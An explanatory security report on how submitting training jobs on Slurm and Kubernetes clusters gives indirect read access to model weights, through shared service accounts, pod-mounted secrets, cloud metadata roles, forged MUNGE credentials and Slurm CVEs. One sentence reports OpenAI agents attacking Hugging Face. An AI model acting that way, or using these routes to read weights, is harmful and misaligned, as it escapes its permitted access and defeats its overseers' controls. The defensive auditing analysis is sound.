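# Training job submission as indirect read access to model weights

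## What links the right to submit a training job to the ability to read model weights?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training programs regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which other programs read later to resume training, adapt the model to a new task or test it. For the largest models, a checkpoint takes up terabytes. It also holds most of what the developer paid for. In a study of how AI companies could protect weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND used an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), so a thief can use stolen weights for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make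 them.

Training happens on clusters, large groups of machines that many teams share. A researcher usually hands a training program to a scheduler, software that decides when and on which machines to run it and then starts it there. Slurm and Kubernetes are two widely used schedulers. The program and its request for machines together make up a job, and the person or program that sends it in is the submitter.

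The link between jobs and weights comes from how storage systems control access. A storage system records which identities may read each file. Some of those identities belong to people and others to software, because training programs also have to open files. A running job therefore has a workload identity, which it uses to get access to other systems. If that identity may read a checkpoint, so may all the code in the job, and the submitter chose that code. A person who isn't allowed to read the checkpoint directly can thus read it by submitting a job that does, even if all the software works correctly.

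Some companies have guarded against this route for years. Google (2019) said that the main purpose of the check it runs before software starts on its own clusters was to limit a malicious insider's ability to "run an unauthorized job that could access user data". Google was concerned about user data rather than weights, but the route is the same.

### From submission to a loaded checkpoint

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so a fine-tuning job cannot begin without a checkpoint. At an imaginary AI company, such a job goes through five steps.

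1. The submitter, a researcher, writes a request. It names the program to run, the number of machines, the location of the checkpoint and, on many systems, the identity under which the job should run.
2. The scheduler establishes who the submitter is and whether that person may submit jobs. If the request names an identity other than the submitter's own, the scheduler should also check for a delegation permission, the right to start a job under such an identity. Many clusters then apply admission control, a set of rules that a request has to satisfy before the cluster accepts it.
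3. The scheduler finds free machines. Software on each machine starts the program under the workload identity and gives it credentials for that identity, or a way to fetch them.
4. The program requests the checkpoint. The storage system looks up whether the workload identity may read that file, finds that it may, and sends the data.
5. The program loads the weights into the memory of the machine's graphics processors, and training begins.

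The scheduler checks the submitter's permissions in step 2, and the storage system checks the workload identity's permissions in step 4. The storage system receives a valid request from an identity it recognises, and no component in this arrangement checks whether the researcher is on the list of people who may read the checkpoint.

The size of this gap depends on the platform. Slurm normally runs a job under the submitter's account. It authenticates the user and group IDs behind each request, according to Slurm's *Authentication Plugins*. Kubernetes runs jobs under service accounts, which are identities for software rather than people, and cloud platforms have equivalents.

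Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the service-account pattern on Borg, the company's internal scheduler. Each Borg job runs as a service identity, which it uses to open data stores, and several jobs may run as the same one. Borg gives each job cryptographic credentials when the job starts. Only the employees responsible for a service may start or change jobs under its identity. AI companies run comparable systems. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI's research infrastructure uses Kubernetes with role-based permissions and admission rules, plus special controls for unreleased weights.

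### Why encrypted storage does not keep the job out

Encrypting stored weights does little to protect them from a training job, because the job needs the decrypted weights. Encryption helps against someone who steals a disk or copies raw data from underneath the storage system, and RAND recommends it for weights even at the lowest of its five security levels, which is meant to protect against amateurs.

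A training job computes directly on the weights. For each batch of examples, the program combines the input with the weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. It measures the error between this output and the desired one, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Doing this on encrypted numbers would be far too slow for a large model, so something has to decrypt the weights on behalf of the workload identity before the computation starts.

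According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its storage service S3 encrypts data as it writes it to disk and decrypts it on access. An authenticated request with the right permissions can therefore open an encrypted object in the same way as an unencrypted one. A training job whose identity has those permissions receives decrypted weights.

Some organisations go further and put the encryption keys in a key management system, a service that stores keys and applies them only for approved identities. RAND asks for this at Security Level 2. An intruder who has permission to read the file but not to use the key cannot decrypt the weights. But a training job needs both permissions, so its identity has them, and so does any code the submitter puts in the job.

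A training job needs the weights, but the researcher's own code may not. RAND argues that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, and that interfaces that resist copying could serve instead. Customer fine-tuning shows that this can work. A customer of a commercial AI service sends in examples, the provider's program does the training, and the customer uses the adapted model without holding its weights. But researchers inside a company often want to change the training program itself, and someone who can change the program that holds the weights can also make it copy them.

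### How code in a job gains access

The simplest link is a shared file system. The machines in a cluster often mount one as an ordinary folder, with checkpoints stored in it as ordinary files. Every running program carries a user number and one or more group numbers. When the program opens a file, the system checks those numbers against the file's permissions for its owner, a group and everybody else. The program needs no password or key. If a team makes its checkpoint folder readable to a group, every job that runs with that group number can read the folder, whatever the job is for.

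A platform can also place a token in the job, in the form of a short piece of signed text that identifies the workload and usually carries an expiry time and an intended recipient. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes placing tokens in files inside the job or in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. It advises against environment variables in production because monitoring and debugging tools often capture them and send them elsewhere.

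On Kubernetes, an agent on each machine requests the token from the cluster's control server and delivers it to the job. The program can present the token directly to services within the cluster. To reach storage outside the cluster, the program sends the token to an identity provider, a service that verifies identities. The provider checks the platform's signature on the token and issues a new credential, which the program uses to open the checkpoint. Working out who can read what requires tracing this exchange, because a service account with few rights inside the cluster may have considerable access outside it.

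Cloud machines also have a metadata service, which supplies information about the machine, including temporary credentials, at an address reachable only locally. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* describes the design. An administrator creates a role, which is a cloud identity with a set of permissions (to read a particular storage bucket, for example), and attaches it to a machine. Programs on the machine then fetch temporary credentials for the role, so developers no longer have to distribute keys to every machine and replace them on schedule. PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) notes that AWS's software tools fetch the credentials automatically, without any configuration by the user.

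The metadata service can give a job access to weights because it identifies callers by machine. Each machine has one role at a time, and many machines can share a role. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that if a local service identifies callers by network address or another machine-wide identifier, any process on the machine can receive the identity; a check that includes the user ID prevents this. So if two teams' jobs run on one machine whose role can read a checkpoint, both jobs may be able to read it unless the platform blocks access to the metadata service, even if neither submitter asked for that role.

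With all of these mechanisms, access depends on the running program's identity, and the program only has to name the file. Security engineers call this ambient authority. A job that loads a checkpoint to train on it makes the same call as a job that loads it to copy it, so the storage system cannot distinguish between them.

### Direct readers and effective readers

Because access follows identity, the names of the people on a checkpoint's access list are a poor guide to who can read it. Call the checkpoint o. Its direct readers, D(o), are the people to whom the storage system itself grants read access. Its effective readers, E(o), are the direct readers together with everyone who can run code under an identity that can read the checkpoint:

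E(o) = D(o) ∪ { u : u can run code as some identity w, and w can read o }

u is a user, w is a workload identity, and ∪ combines two sets, counting each member once. If every job runs as the user who submitted it, w is the same as u and the second set adds nobody. The condition is about running code, which is slightly broader than submitting jobs, because someone who can edit a script that another person's job loads also satisfies it.

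In an invented example, a company names 8 people as direct readers of its newest checkpoint. It also gives read access to one service account, because training jobs have to load the checkpoint. All training jobs run under that account, and 120 people, including the 8, may submit them. D(o) then has 8 members and E(o) has 120, so an auditor who counted only the people on the access list would miss 112 readers.

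If the company takes all 8 names off the list, E(o) is still 120, because those 8 people can still submit jobs. The company could instead leave the list alone, withdraw read access from the shared account and create a second account for the jobs that need this checkpoint. If 20 people, including those 8, may submit jobs under the new account, E(o) falls to 20.

A shared identity also makes it harder to tell who accessed the weights. Even RAND's lowest security level calls for a log of which account accessed them and when. In the example, that log shows the same account name for all 120 people, so an investigator has to match it against the scheduler's records to find out whose job it was.

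Access can also pass through a chain of identities, because a workload identity can itself have the right to start jobs, as accounts for automated pipelines often do. Suppose u may run code only as w₁, which cannot read the checkpoint, but w₁ may start jobs as w₂, which can. Then u can submit a job whose code submits another job, so u belongs in E(o). The formula covers such cases only if "can run code as" includes running code through any number of intermediate identities. One can find everyone by starting with the identities that can read the checkpoint, adding every person and identity that can run code as one of them, and repeating with the newcomers until a round adds nobody. Suppose the invented company has a nightly testing account that may start jobs under the shared account, and 15 further people can edit the code it runs. E(o) then rises from 120 to 135 without any change to the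 storage system.

On Kubernetes, a single permission can create many of these links at once. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can create workloads in a namespace (a named division of a cluster) also gets the access of any service account there.

Some security practice already reflects the idea of effective readers. Google's stated aim on Borg is that employees acting alone cannot reach user data "directly or indirectly" without authorisation. RAND's benchmark for Security Level 2 treats both direct access to the weights and "code that can access the weights" as sensitive interactions, and requires a hardware security key and a record for each. That benchmark does not require a small E(o), though. It allows access for the whole relevant development team, which at a large company could well be 120 people. Reducing the number of people with authorised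 access becomes a central goal only at Security Level 3, where the threat includes insiders.

### The confused deputy

A related failure in computer security is called the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was in a system directory. It had special permission to write files there so that it could collect statistics on which language features people used. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating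 system let it overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its user and its own special permission, and could not specify which one to use for a given file.

The same thing can happen with a service that converts checkpoints from one file format to another. Suppose anyone in the company can call it with the name of a checkpoint and an output folder, and the service reads the checkpoint using its own identity, which has broad access. Unless the service checks that the caller may read that checkpoint, the caller can get a converted copy of any model the service can read.

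A shared training account fits Hardy's confused deputy less closely. No program is tricked, because administrators gave 120 people the use of the account and the scheduler carries out their requests as designed. The submitter also controls far more than Hardy's user did. That user only supplied a file name to a program somebody else had written, while the submitter of a training job supplies the program. A conversion service can check its caller, but a check inside a training job does little if the submitter can delete it, so access has to be decided before the code starts or outside the job.

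Tymshare first tried a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use, so users can pass on only the access they already have. Similarly, a submitter on a training cluster would give the job a credential for one checkpoint, which a submitter without access to that checkpoint would not have.

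### Where the boundary might lie

If 120 people can read a checkpoint whose access list names only 8, the company may in effect be deciding who gets the weights when its scheduler accepts a job, because anyone who can start code under an identity that can read the weights can read them too. Google's clusters work on this principle. Borg's central controller checks each new job against a policy for its service identity and issues the job's certificate only if the job complies, even when the employee who submitted it was otherwise authorised to start it. OpenAI likewise reported in August 2026 that it had reviewed the workloads on its research clusters one by one after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The strongest check of this kind is human review of the code, but Google concedes that iterative development of machine-learning code is poorly suited to review before the code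 runs, and it relies on other controls there.

The more traditional candidate is the storage system, which holds the checkpoint and can refuse any identity. On this view, a large E(o) is a mistake in the storage permissions, because somebody gave read access to an account that too many people can use. However, the storage system can't distinguish between submitters who share an account unless the credential carries more than the account's name. Google partly combines the two approaches by letting the owners of a service restrict its data to jobs that meet particular deployment requirements.

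A company can also let many jobs read the weights but set an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the cluster in a given time. The size of checkpoints favours this approach. RAND assumes that models of several terabytes are easier to guard against copying than small files, and at Security Level 4 it calls for hardware that limits the rate of output. With a strict enough limit, 120 effective readers might be tolerable, since none of them could copy the file out of the cluster. Each could still run the model inside the cluster without the company's usual restrictions on its use.

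## On a Slurm cluster, whose file permissions does a job use?

A Slurm job normally uses the file permissions of the person who submitted it. Slurm verifies who submitted the job, then starts the program on a different machine under that person's user and group IDs, which the file system checks. Researchers who cannot open a checkpoint directly therefore cannot open it from a job either.

Users log in to a login node, or submit host, and submit their jobs from there. A controller machine runs slurmctld, a daemon (a program that runs permanently in the background) that decides when and where each job runs. Each compute node (a machine that does the training) runs another daemon, slurmd, which starts the jobs.

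### How Slurm identifies the submitter

Slurm needs a credential with each request to verify who sent it, because anyone could write a program that sends a colleague's user number. By default, the credential comes from MUNGE, a separate authentication service for clusters.

1. The submitter runs a Slurm command on the login node, and the command requests a credential from the MUNGE daemon on the same machine.
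2. The MUNGE daemon obtains the command's user and group numbers from the operating system, so the command cannot supply false ones.
3. The daemon writes the numbers and the current time into a credential and protects it with a secret key.
4. The command sends the credential to the controller with the job request. The controller's own MUNGE daemon, which has the same key, checks that nobody has altered the credential and that it is recent.
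5. The controller takes the user and group numbers from the credential and treats the request as coming from that user.

SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, says in its *Quick Start Administrator Guide* that administrators must put the same MUNGE key on every machine and keep the clocks synchronized. Since version 23.11, Slurm has also had its own authentication method, which works similarly and also depends on a shared key, but SchedMD still recommends MUNGE.

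Slurm's controller can also accept requests that carry a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of text that identifies the user. A token works for whoever holds it, so someone with a copy of a colleague's token could submit jobs as that colleague.

Any machine that holds the shared key can produce a valid credential for any user. Ordinary users cannot read the key file, but root, the administrator account on a Linux machine, can read every file there. Some companies let researchers submit jobs from their own workstations, and SchedMD warns that users with root access on such a machine could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. Those jobs can read far more than the user's own files.

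### How the job gets the submitter's user number

The controller must then get the program running on another machine under the right user ID. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes the sequence for programs that a user starts with srun, Slurm's launch command.

1. The controller runs any plugins that the site has installed to modify requests, and checks that the options are valid for this user. It then picks machines or puts the job in a queue. It also records the submitter's user and group numbers in a credential, and any later part of the job has to come from the same user and group.
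2. When the user launches a program within the job, the controller returns a digitally signed credential that identifies the machines to use.
3. The launch command sends this credential and the name of the program to slurmd on the first machine. That daemon checks the signature and forwards the request to the other machines.
4. On each machine, slurmd starts a helper program, slurmstepd, to manage this part of the job.
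5. The helper sets up networking and a way to keep track of the job's processes. It then changes its own user ID to the submitter's.
6. Finally, it connects the program's input and output, sets its environment variables and starts it.

The controller is not directly involved in steps 3 to 6, which reduces its workload on large clusters. The compute nodes rely on the signature instead.

slurmd has to run as root. On Linux, an ordinary program cannot take on another user's number, but a program running as root can, and once it has given up root completely it cannot return. The helper makes this change before it starts any of the submitter's code, so that code never has root's permissions. A batch job, in which the user hands over a script to run later, likewise has a helper on its first machine that runs the script.

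File access also depends on group numbers, and a user can belong to many groups. SchedMD's *nss_slurm* describes an optional plugin with which the controller sends the user's identity and group memberships, as they appear on the controller, with each launch. SchedMD warns of "unexpected consequences" if the controller and the compute nodes have different information. For example, if the controller's information is out of date, a job could still have a group from which an administrator has just removed its submitter. Even with current information, a running program keeps the groups it started with, so removing someone from a group does not affect their running jobs.

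### Why submitting a job adds no readers

Suppose the invented company from the previous section, with 8 direct readers and 120 submitters, runs its training on Slurm in this way. One of the 112 submitters who aren't direct readers submits a job that names the checkpoint. The controller accepts the job because the request is valid, but when the program runs and tries to open the checkpoint, the file system denies access. In the earlier formula, every workload identity w is the same as its user u, so E(o) stays at 8.

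Slurm also lets only root submit a job as another user, so ordinary users have no delegation permission to misuse. Because each job runs under its submitter's user ID, a log of file access shows whose job opened the checkpoint.

This protection is inconvenient for the company, however, because anyone who wants to fine-tune the checkpoint needs direct read access, which also lets them copy the file from the login node without submitting a job. If 40 researchers need to fine-tune the model, all 40 must be on the access list. Administrators may take shortcuts to avoid adding people one at a time, and some of those shortcuts effectively give many more people read access than anyone intended.

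### Shared logins and broad groups

One shortcut is a project account, a single Linux user that a whole team can act as. (Slurm's own "accounts" are billing categories.) Project accounts are useful because a training run may last for months, and if its files belong to one researcher, the team has a problem when that person leaves.

Suppose the 8 direct readers create a project account that owns the checkpoint, and 30 people, including those 8, can submit jobs as that user. All 30 can then read the weights. Slurm still starts each job under the user ID in the request, but that ID no longer identifies a person.

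Software that submits jobs for its users can have the same effect. Determined AI's training platform, for example, has a launcher service that submits to Slurm under one account. According to Determined AI's *HPC Launcher Security Considerations*, this should be a non-privileged account, but it has permission to change the ownership of a directory tree. The launcher gives the directory tree to the individual user before the job starts and takes it back afterwards. This suggests that jobs run as individual users, so the file system still checks each user's own permissions. But the launcher's account has some power over other people's files, so the company has to protect it closely. If a simpler platform ran every job under its own account, each of its users could effectively read whatever that account could read.

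If a group containing all 120 researchers can read the checkpoint folder, then D(o) itself is 120, even if the team believes only the 8 people on its list have access. Submitting jobs adds nobody here either, since all 120 could open the file from the login node.

It is easy to open up a checkpoint in this way by accident, because programs save checkpoints automatically and the new files get default permissions. On Linux, these depend on the umask, a setting that lists which permissions to remove. SchedMD's installation manual notes that with a umask of 0022, new directories are readable by everyone and writable only by their owner. The manual is discussing directories created during Slurm's installation, but the same rule applies to those a training program creates for its checkpoints. Unless the program sets stricter permissions or a directory higher up blocks access, every user of the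 cluster can read the checkpoints.

### Network file systems that accept a node's word

Checkpoints for large models are usually kept on separate storage machines, which the compute nodes reach over the network. In that setup, the compute node tracks which user a program belongs to, but a different machine holds the file.

In the traditional mode of NFS, a widely used protocol for sharing files in this way, the compute node attaches a user number and group numbers to each request. The server compares these with the file's permissions. It may also check that the request comes from a permitted machine, but it cannot check that the user number is correct.

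A normal job can't exploit this, because the node's operating system fills in the numbers and the submitter's code cannot change them. Someone with root on the node can, because root can start a program under any user's number. Many NFS servers treat requests from root as coming from a user without privileges, but this does not help much here, because a request from a program that root has started under a direct reader's number looks like any other request from that reader.

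The effective readers therefore include everyone who can become root on any machine that mounts the storage. Suppose the invented company has 10 system administrators, and 25 researchers have root on workstations that mount the checkpoint folder. If none of these 35 people is among the 8 direct readers, E(o) is 43. The 25 researchers are probably easier to overlook, because nobody gave them any rights on the cluster's own machines. A submitter who breaks out of a container and becomes root on a compute node would also become an effective reader, as a later section explains.

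NFS can also use Kerberos, in which users prove their identity with cryptographic tickets. The server then requires a valid ticket as well as a user ID. Someone with root on one node could still take the tickets of users who have jobs there, but could no longer act as a user who has never used that machine.

Conflicting user or group numbers can expose files even without an attacker. SchedMD requires these numbers to be the same across the cluster. If a company joins two clusters that gave user number 2041 to different people, a file server that identifies users by number will treat them as one person and let each read the other's files.

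### Object storage keys and cloud roles

Many developers keep checkpoints in object storage such as Amazon's S3, which authorizes requests by cloud credential, not Linux user ID. Access to these checkpoints therefore depends on where the job gets its credential, and Slurm's change of user ID on the compute node doesn't affect it.

The earlier result still holds if each researcher has a personal key. By default, Slurm copies the submitter's environment variables into a batch job, so the job can use a personal key stored there to access the storage service under the researcher's own identity. But if the cluster's administrators put one key in a configuration file that every job can read, all 120 submitters can use it.

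A cloud role attached to the compute nodes has the same result, without anyone having to put a key anywhere. Unless administrators restrict it, the metadata service described in the previous section gives the role's credentials to any program on the node. If the role can read the checkpoint bucket, E(o) is 120, as with the shared service account, even though each job runs under its submitter's own user number.

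A company may not notice this when it moves a cluster to the cloud. Suppose its checkpoints used to be on a file server that enforced the list of 8. The administrators copy them to a bucket, give the compute nodes a role that can read it, and leave Slurm unchanged. The jobs still run under the same user numbers, and an audit of Linux permissions would find nothing wrong.

Some clusters mount a bucket as an ordinary folder. The mounting software often opens the bucket with one key or role and shows the files with permissions taken from its own settings. If those settings let every user read the folder, the original access list has no effect.

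### What Slurm's own limits control

Slurm has its own system of accounts and limits, which an auditor could mistake for access control over data. Its basic unit is the association, a combination of cluster, bank account, user and, optionally, partition (*resource_limits.shtml*, Debian's copy of Slurm's documentation). Administrators can require jobs to have a valid association and can attach limits to associations, but Slurm enforces these rules only if they turn enforcement on.

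A partition is a group of machines that acts as a queue, with its own permitted users, time limits and job sizes. Quality of service is a label on a job. According to SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)*, it affects the job's scheduling priority, resource limits and preemption (interrupting one job to make room for another).

All of these settings control who gets machines, how many and for how long, but none of them changes the user ID under which a program opens a file. A researcher who loses access to the company's largest partition can still read all the same checkpoints from a smaller partition or the login node.

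A partition can still affect access indirectly. If only the machines in one partition mount the checkpoint storage or have the cloud role, then the list of people who may use that partition determines who can run code on machines with access to the weights. The company also has to block other ways onto those machines. SchedMD notes that Slurm "does not by itself limit access to allocated compute nodes" and offers a separate module that stops users from logging in to nodes where they have no job. Without that module or an equivalent, a person outside the partition might log in to one of its nodes directly and use the node's role.

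### When MUNGE itself fails

The conclusion that submission adds no readers depends on the credentials being genuine. On 10 February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer disclosed a flaw in the MUNGE daemon (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). The daemon did not check the length given for one field of a message against the space available, so too large a length could make it write past the end of a block of memory. An attacker could use this error to extract key material from the daemon's memory and then forge credentials for any user. The flaw affected versions 0.5 to 0.5.17, and version 0.5.18 fixed it.

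The attacker had to run code on a machine with a MUNGE daemon, which every submitter on such a cluster can do by submitting a job. With the key, a submitter could send the controller a request that appeared to come from one of the 8 direct readers, and Slurm would start the job under that reader's number. The file server would then correctly apply the reader's permissions. So on an unpatched cluster, all 120 submitters could have become effective readers, even though every file permission was right.

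Wickberg (2026), in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, wrote for Slurm's maintainers that clusters should treat the flaw "as if it were local-root exploit", meaning one that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. This warning is stronger than the official severity score of 7.7 out of 10 might suggest, and it is right for a cluster that holds valuable weights. Dunlap knew of no attacks using the flaw, but EGI's *CRITICAL Risk MUNGE buffer overflow vulnerability* (2026) reported that somebody had developed a working proof of concept. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, gave its members until 1 April to patch or otherwise protect their systems, and said that sites that failed to act risked suspension.

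The maintainers disagreed about whether sites should replace their MUNGE keys after patching. Dunlap advised sites to schedule a maintenance window and generate new keys, and OSG (2026), a consortium that supports shared research computing, gave the same advice as a precaution. Wickberg recommended against replacing keys at sites that patched promptly, because there was no safe way to change a MUNGE key while the cluster was running.

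The dispute is about how likely it is that someone had already taken the key, since a stolen key still works after the patch. For a university cluster that patched within a day, Wickberg's advice seems reasonable. A company whose cluster can read frontier model weights has much more to lose from a stolen key than from a few hours of downtime, so it should probably replace the key anyway.

Clusters on Slurm's own authentication method were not affected. That method also makes keys easier to replace. Since version 24.05, Slurm can hold several keys, so administrators can add a new one without restarting the whole cluster at once. But sites on MUNGE could not switch quickly, because it was not safe to change methods while jobs were running.

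### Flaws in Slurm's privileged programs

Slurm's own code has also had security flaws, some more relevant to reading weights than others. SchedMD announced a batch of fixes on 2 September 2026 (*slurm-announce*, 2026).

CVE-2026-65108 is the flaw that bears most directly on reading files. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* describes it as an attacker-controlled memory overflow in slurmstepd while that program is running as root. Slurmstepd later changes to the submitter's user ID, so the flaw affects the short period before the change. An attacker who took control of slurmstepd in that period would have root on the node and could read any file on it. If the file server accepts the node's user IDs, the attacker could also read any checkpoint on the server. Some overflows only crash the program, without giving an attacker control. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-65108* (2026) scores the flaw 8.8 out of 10,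 with a high impact on confidentiality.

CVE-2026-65107 allows a user to write files, not read them. It affects sbcast, a Slurm tool that copies a file to all the machines in a job. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*, a user could alter the list of additional groups sent with the transfer and so write to a path that was normally off limits. The missing check was on shared libraries, files of code that several programs use, which could bypass the security checks, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026). The flaw doesn't reveal a checkpoint by itself, but it could matter indirectly if a user overwrote a script that a direct reader's job later runs, a kind of route covered in a later section.

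An older flaw in the same tool may have been more serious for read access. GCVE's *GHSA-3J4P-QC5M-WQGH* (2023) records that attackers could change their group list and open files using groups they did not belong to. In the invented company, a checkpoint that only a group of 8 can read is protected only if the group list is correct.

Not all clusters receive such fixes. Google updated the default system images for its managed Slurm service in late August 2026, but said that images with an older NVIDIA driver would not get the patch for CVE-2026-65107. Debian lists version 12 as still vulnerable.

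Debian's *CVE-2026-65109* describes another flaw from the September batch, which could let an attacker remove files on a compute node. An attacker could use it to destroy a checkpoint stored there but not to read one.

Two other flaws concern Slurm's administrative roles. SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes three of these roles. Coordinators manage the users and limits of one billing account. Operators can change any entry in the accounting database. Administrators can do that too, and can alter anything on the controller as if they were root. SUSE's *CVE-2025-43904* records that a coordinator could promote a user to administrator, and Debian's *CVE-2026-65140* records that an operator could alter administrator accounts.

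Neither flaw lets an attacker open a file directly. The accounting database holds no checkpoints, and an Administrator's own jobs still run under that person's user number. But the controller issues the credentials that compute nodes accept, so someone who can change its settings at will may be able to affect how other people's jobs run. The severity scores for the coordinator flaw reflect this uncertainty. MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of security flaws, scored it 4.2 out of 10 with a low impact on confidentiality, while the Linux company SUSE scored it 7.8 with a high impact.

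The number of people who could have used the coordinator flaw depends on how many coordinators a site appoints. Brigham Young University makes every faculty member the coordinator of their research group's account, according to BYU's *Slurm Account Coordinator*. An AI company that made every team leader a coordinator would have given each of them a possible path to Administrator until it installed the fix.

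## On Kubernetes, what does the right to create a pod include?

Anyone allowed to create a job on Kubernetes can usually run it under any service account in the same namespace, including one that can read weights they cannot. A Slurm job normally runs under its submitter's own user ID, so it can read only what the submitter can read.

### Pods, namespaces and roles

A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. It consists of one or more containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. The containers in a pod all run on the same machine, called a node. A large training run uses many pods, often one per node. The request for a pod specifies the program to run, the hardware it needs, the service account it runs under and any storage to attach.

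People and programs create a pod by sending a request to the API server, the cluster's central control server. The scheduler picks a node for the pod, and then an agent on that node called the kubelet starts it.

Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, often one for each team or project. Each pod and each service account belongs to a single namespace. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every namespace has an account called default, and a pod runs under that account if its request doesn't include an account name. The default account starts with almost no rights in the cluster.

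Most clusters use role-based access control to decide who may do what. An administrator writes a role, which lists permitted actions on types of object (creating pods, for example), and gives it to people, groups or service accounts. A role can apply to one namespace or to the whole cluster. Roles can add permissions but not take them away.

### What comes with the right to create pods

Some of the access that comes with pod creation is not listed in any role. The Kubernetes project warns that people who can create workloads in a namespace can also gain access to the secrets and volumes that pods there can attach, and to the API rights of every service account there. A secret is a small object for data such as passwords and keys. A volume is storage that appears as a folder inside the pod.

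A volume may contain a checkpoint, a secret may contain a key to the bucket that holds it, and a service account may have a cloud role that can read that bucket. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, someone who attaches a volume meant for other workloads may be able to change its contents, so a submitter might be able to replace a checkpoint as well as copy it.

Ordinary file permissions protect a volume less on Kubernetes than on Slurm. A pod request can specify the user ID that the program runs as, and by default Kubernetes doesn't check whether that ID belongs to the person who sent the request. If the volume comes from a file server that accepts the IDs it receives without verifying them, a submitter could request the ID of someone with direct read access.

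The Pod Security Standards do not prevent this. They are three sets of rules, ranging from no restrictions to strict ones, that a cluster can enforce on the pods in a namespace, mainly to stop pods from escaping their isolation and taking over the node. According to Kubernetes' *Security*, even the strictest set lets pods attach secrets, volumes and service account tokens, and run as any user number except 0, which belongs to root. None of the three sets restricts the choice of service account.

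### How a pod gets a secret that its creator may not read

Suppose the invented company keeps the key to its checkpoint bucket in a secret and lets only the 8 direct readers read secrets. Any of the other 112 researchers who can create pods in the secret's namespace can still get the key.

1. The researcher asks the API server for the secret. The server checks whether this person may read secrets in the namespace, and refuses.
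2. The researcher then requests a pod and names the secret as something to attach. The server checks whether this person may create pods in the namespace, and accepts the request.
3. The scheduler assigns the pod to a node. The kubelet on that node asks for the secret under its own identity. Kubernetes lets a kubelet read what the pods on its node need, so the server sends the secret.
4. The kubelet puts the secret into the pod as a file or an environment variable, and the researcher's program reads it there.

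The API server accepts the request in step 2 because it authorizes requests using only a few attributes, including the user, the action, the type of object and the namespace. The secret's name is a field inside the pod request, and the server does not consider such fields during authorization. Kubernetes leaves rules about them to admission control, which runs afterwards.

The kubelet's role is similar to that of the compiler in Hardy's story. Tymshare had not foreseen its problem, but the Kubernetes project states openly that anyone who is allowed to create a pod in a namespace can read any secret there. That includes people who create pods indirectly, through another kind of object.

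Kubernetes has a query that tells administrators whether a given user may take a given action, but the answer can mislead an auditor. If an administrator asks whether a researcher without direct access to secrets may read them, the answer is no, which is correct for a direct read. To find the indirect route through a pod, the administrator has to know to check who can create pods.

### How a service account gets access to a storage bucket

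A key stored in a secret often works until someone replaces it, so many companies avoid storing cloud keys in the cluster. Instead, they use workload identity federation, in which a cloud provider accepts a service account's token as proof of identity. *KEP-4412*, a Kubernetes design proposal, explains that the project made its tokens match those of OpenID Connect, a widely used identity standard, so services outside the cluster can check them.

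In a typical arrangement, access to a checkpoint works as follows.

1. An administrator registers the cluster with the cloud provider, so that the provider can obtain the public keys that verify the cluster's tokens.
2. The administrator creates a cloud role that can read the checkpoint bucket and adds a trust rule to it. The rule names the cluster, the namespace and the service account that may use the role.
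3. When a pod starts under that service account, the kubelet obtains a token for it from the API server and places the token in the pod.
4. A software library in the pod sends the token to the cloud provider's token service.
5. The token service checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, and compares the service account with the trust rule. If everything matches, it returns temporary credentials for the role.
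6. The program uses those credentials to read the checkpoint.

After step 2, anyone who can create pods in that namespace can also read the bucket. Identifying these people requires comparing the cloud provider's records with the cluster's.

The trust rule can also be too broad. Some administrators make it accept every service account in a namespace so that they don't have to update it each time a team adds one. Every pod in the namespace can then use the role, even if its submitter never chose an account.

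The token does not show who submitted the job. According to *KEP-4193*, Kubernetes added the node's name to pod tokens but explicitly excluded information about the requester.

A copied token can also remain usable after its pod is deleted. A service that checks the token with the API server can detect the deletion immediately, but one that only verifies the signature, as cloud token services generally do, accepts the token until it expires. The temporary credentials expire separately. Deleting a suspicious pod therefore may not immediately end its access to the bucket.

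### 120 people in one namespace

Suppose the company runs all its training in one namespace, which also contains the service account that can read the checkpoint. All 120 researchers may create pods there, so each of them can run code as that account. E(o) in the earlier formula is therefore 120, although the bucket's access list still has 8 people on it.

Earlier, the company reduced E(o) to 20 by creating a second account for the jobs that needed the checkpoint. On Kubernetes this doesn't work if the second account is in the same namespace. The company can ask 100 researchers to use the ordinary account, but any of them can name the second account in a pod request, so E(o) stays at 120.

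Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* recommends a separate service account for each workload and advises against giving any role to the default account. This limits what a faulty or hijacked program can do, because each program gets only the access it needs, but it doesn't restrict a submitter who deliberately picks a more powerful account.

An administrator can turn off automatic token delivery for a service account, but this doesn't restrict the submitter either, because the submitter writes the pod request, and a setting there overrides the one on the account.

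Moving the weight-reading account into a new namespace where only 20 people may create pods does work. A pod can use only the service accounts of its own namespace, so the other 100 researchers can no longer create pods that use the account. E(o) falls to 20, plus any administrators who may create pods throughout the cluster.

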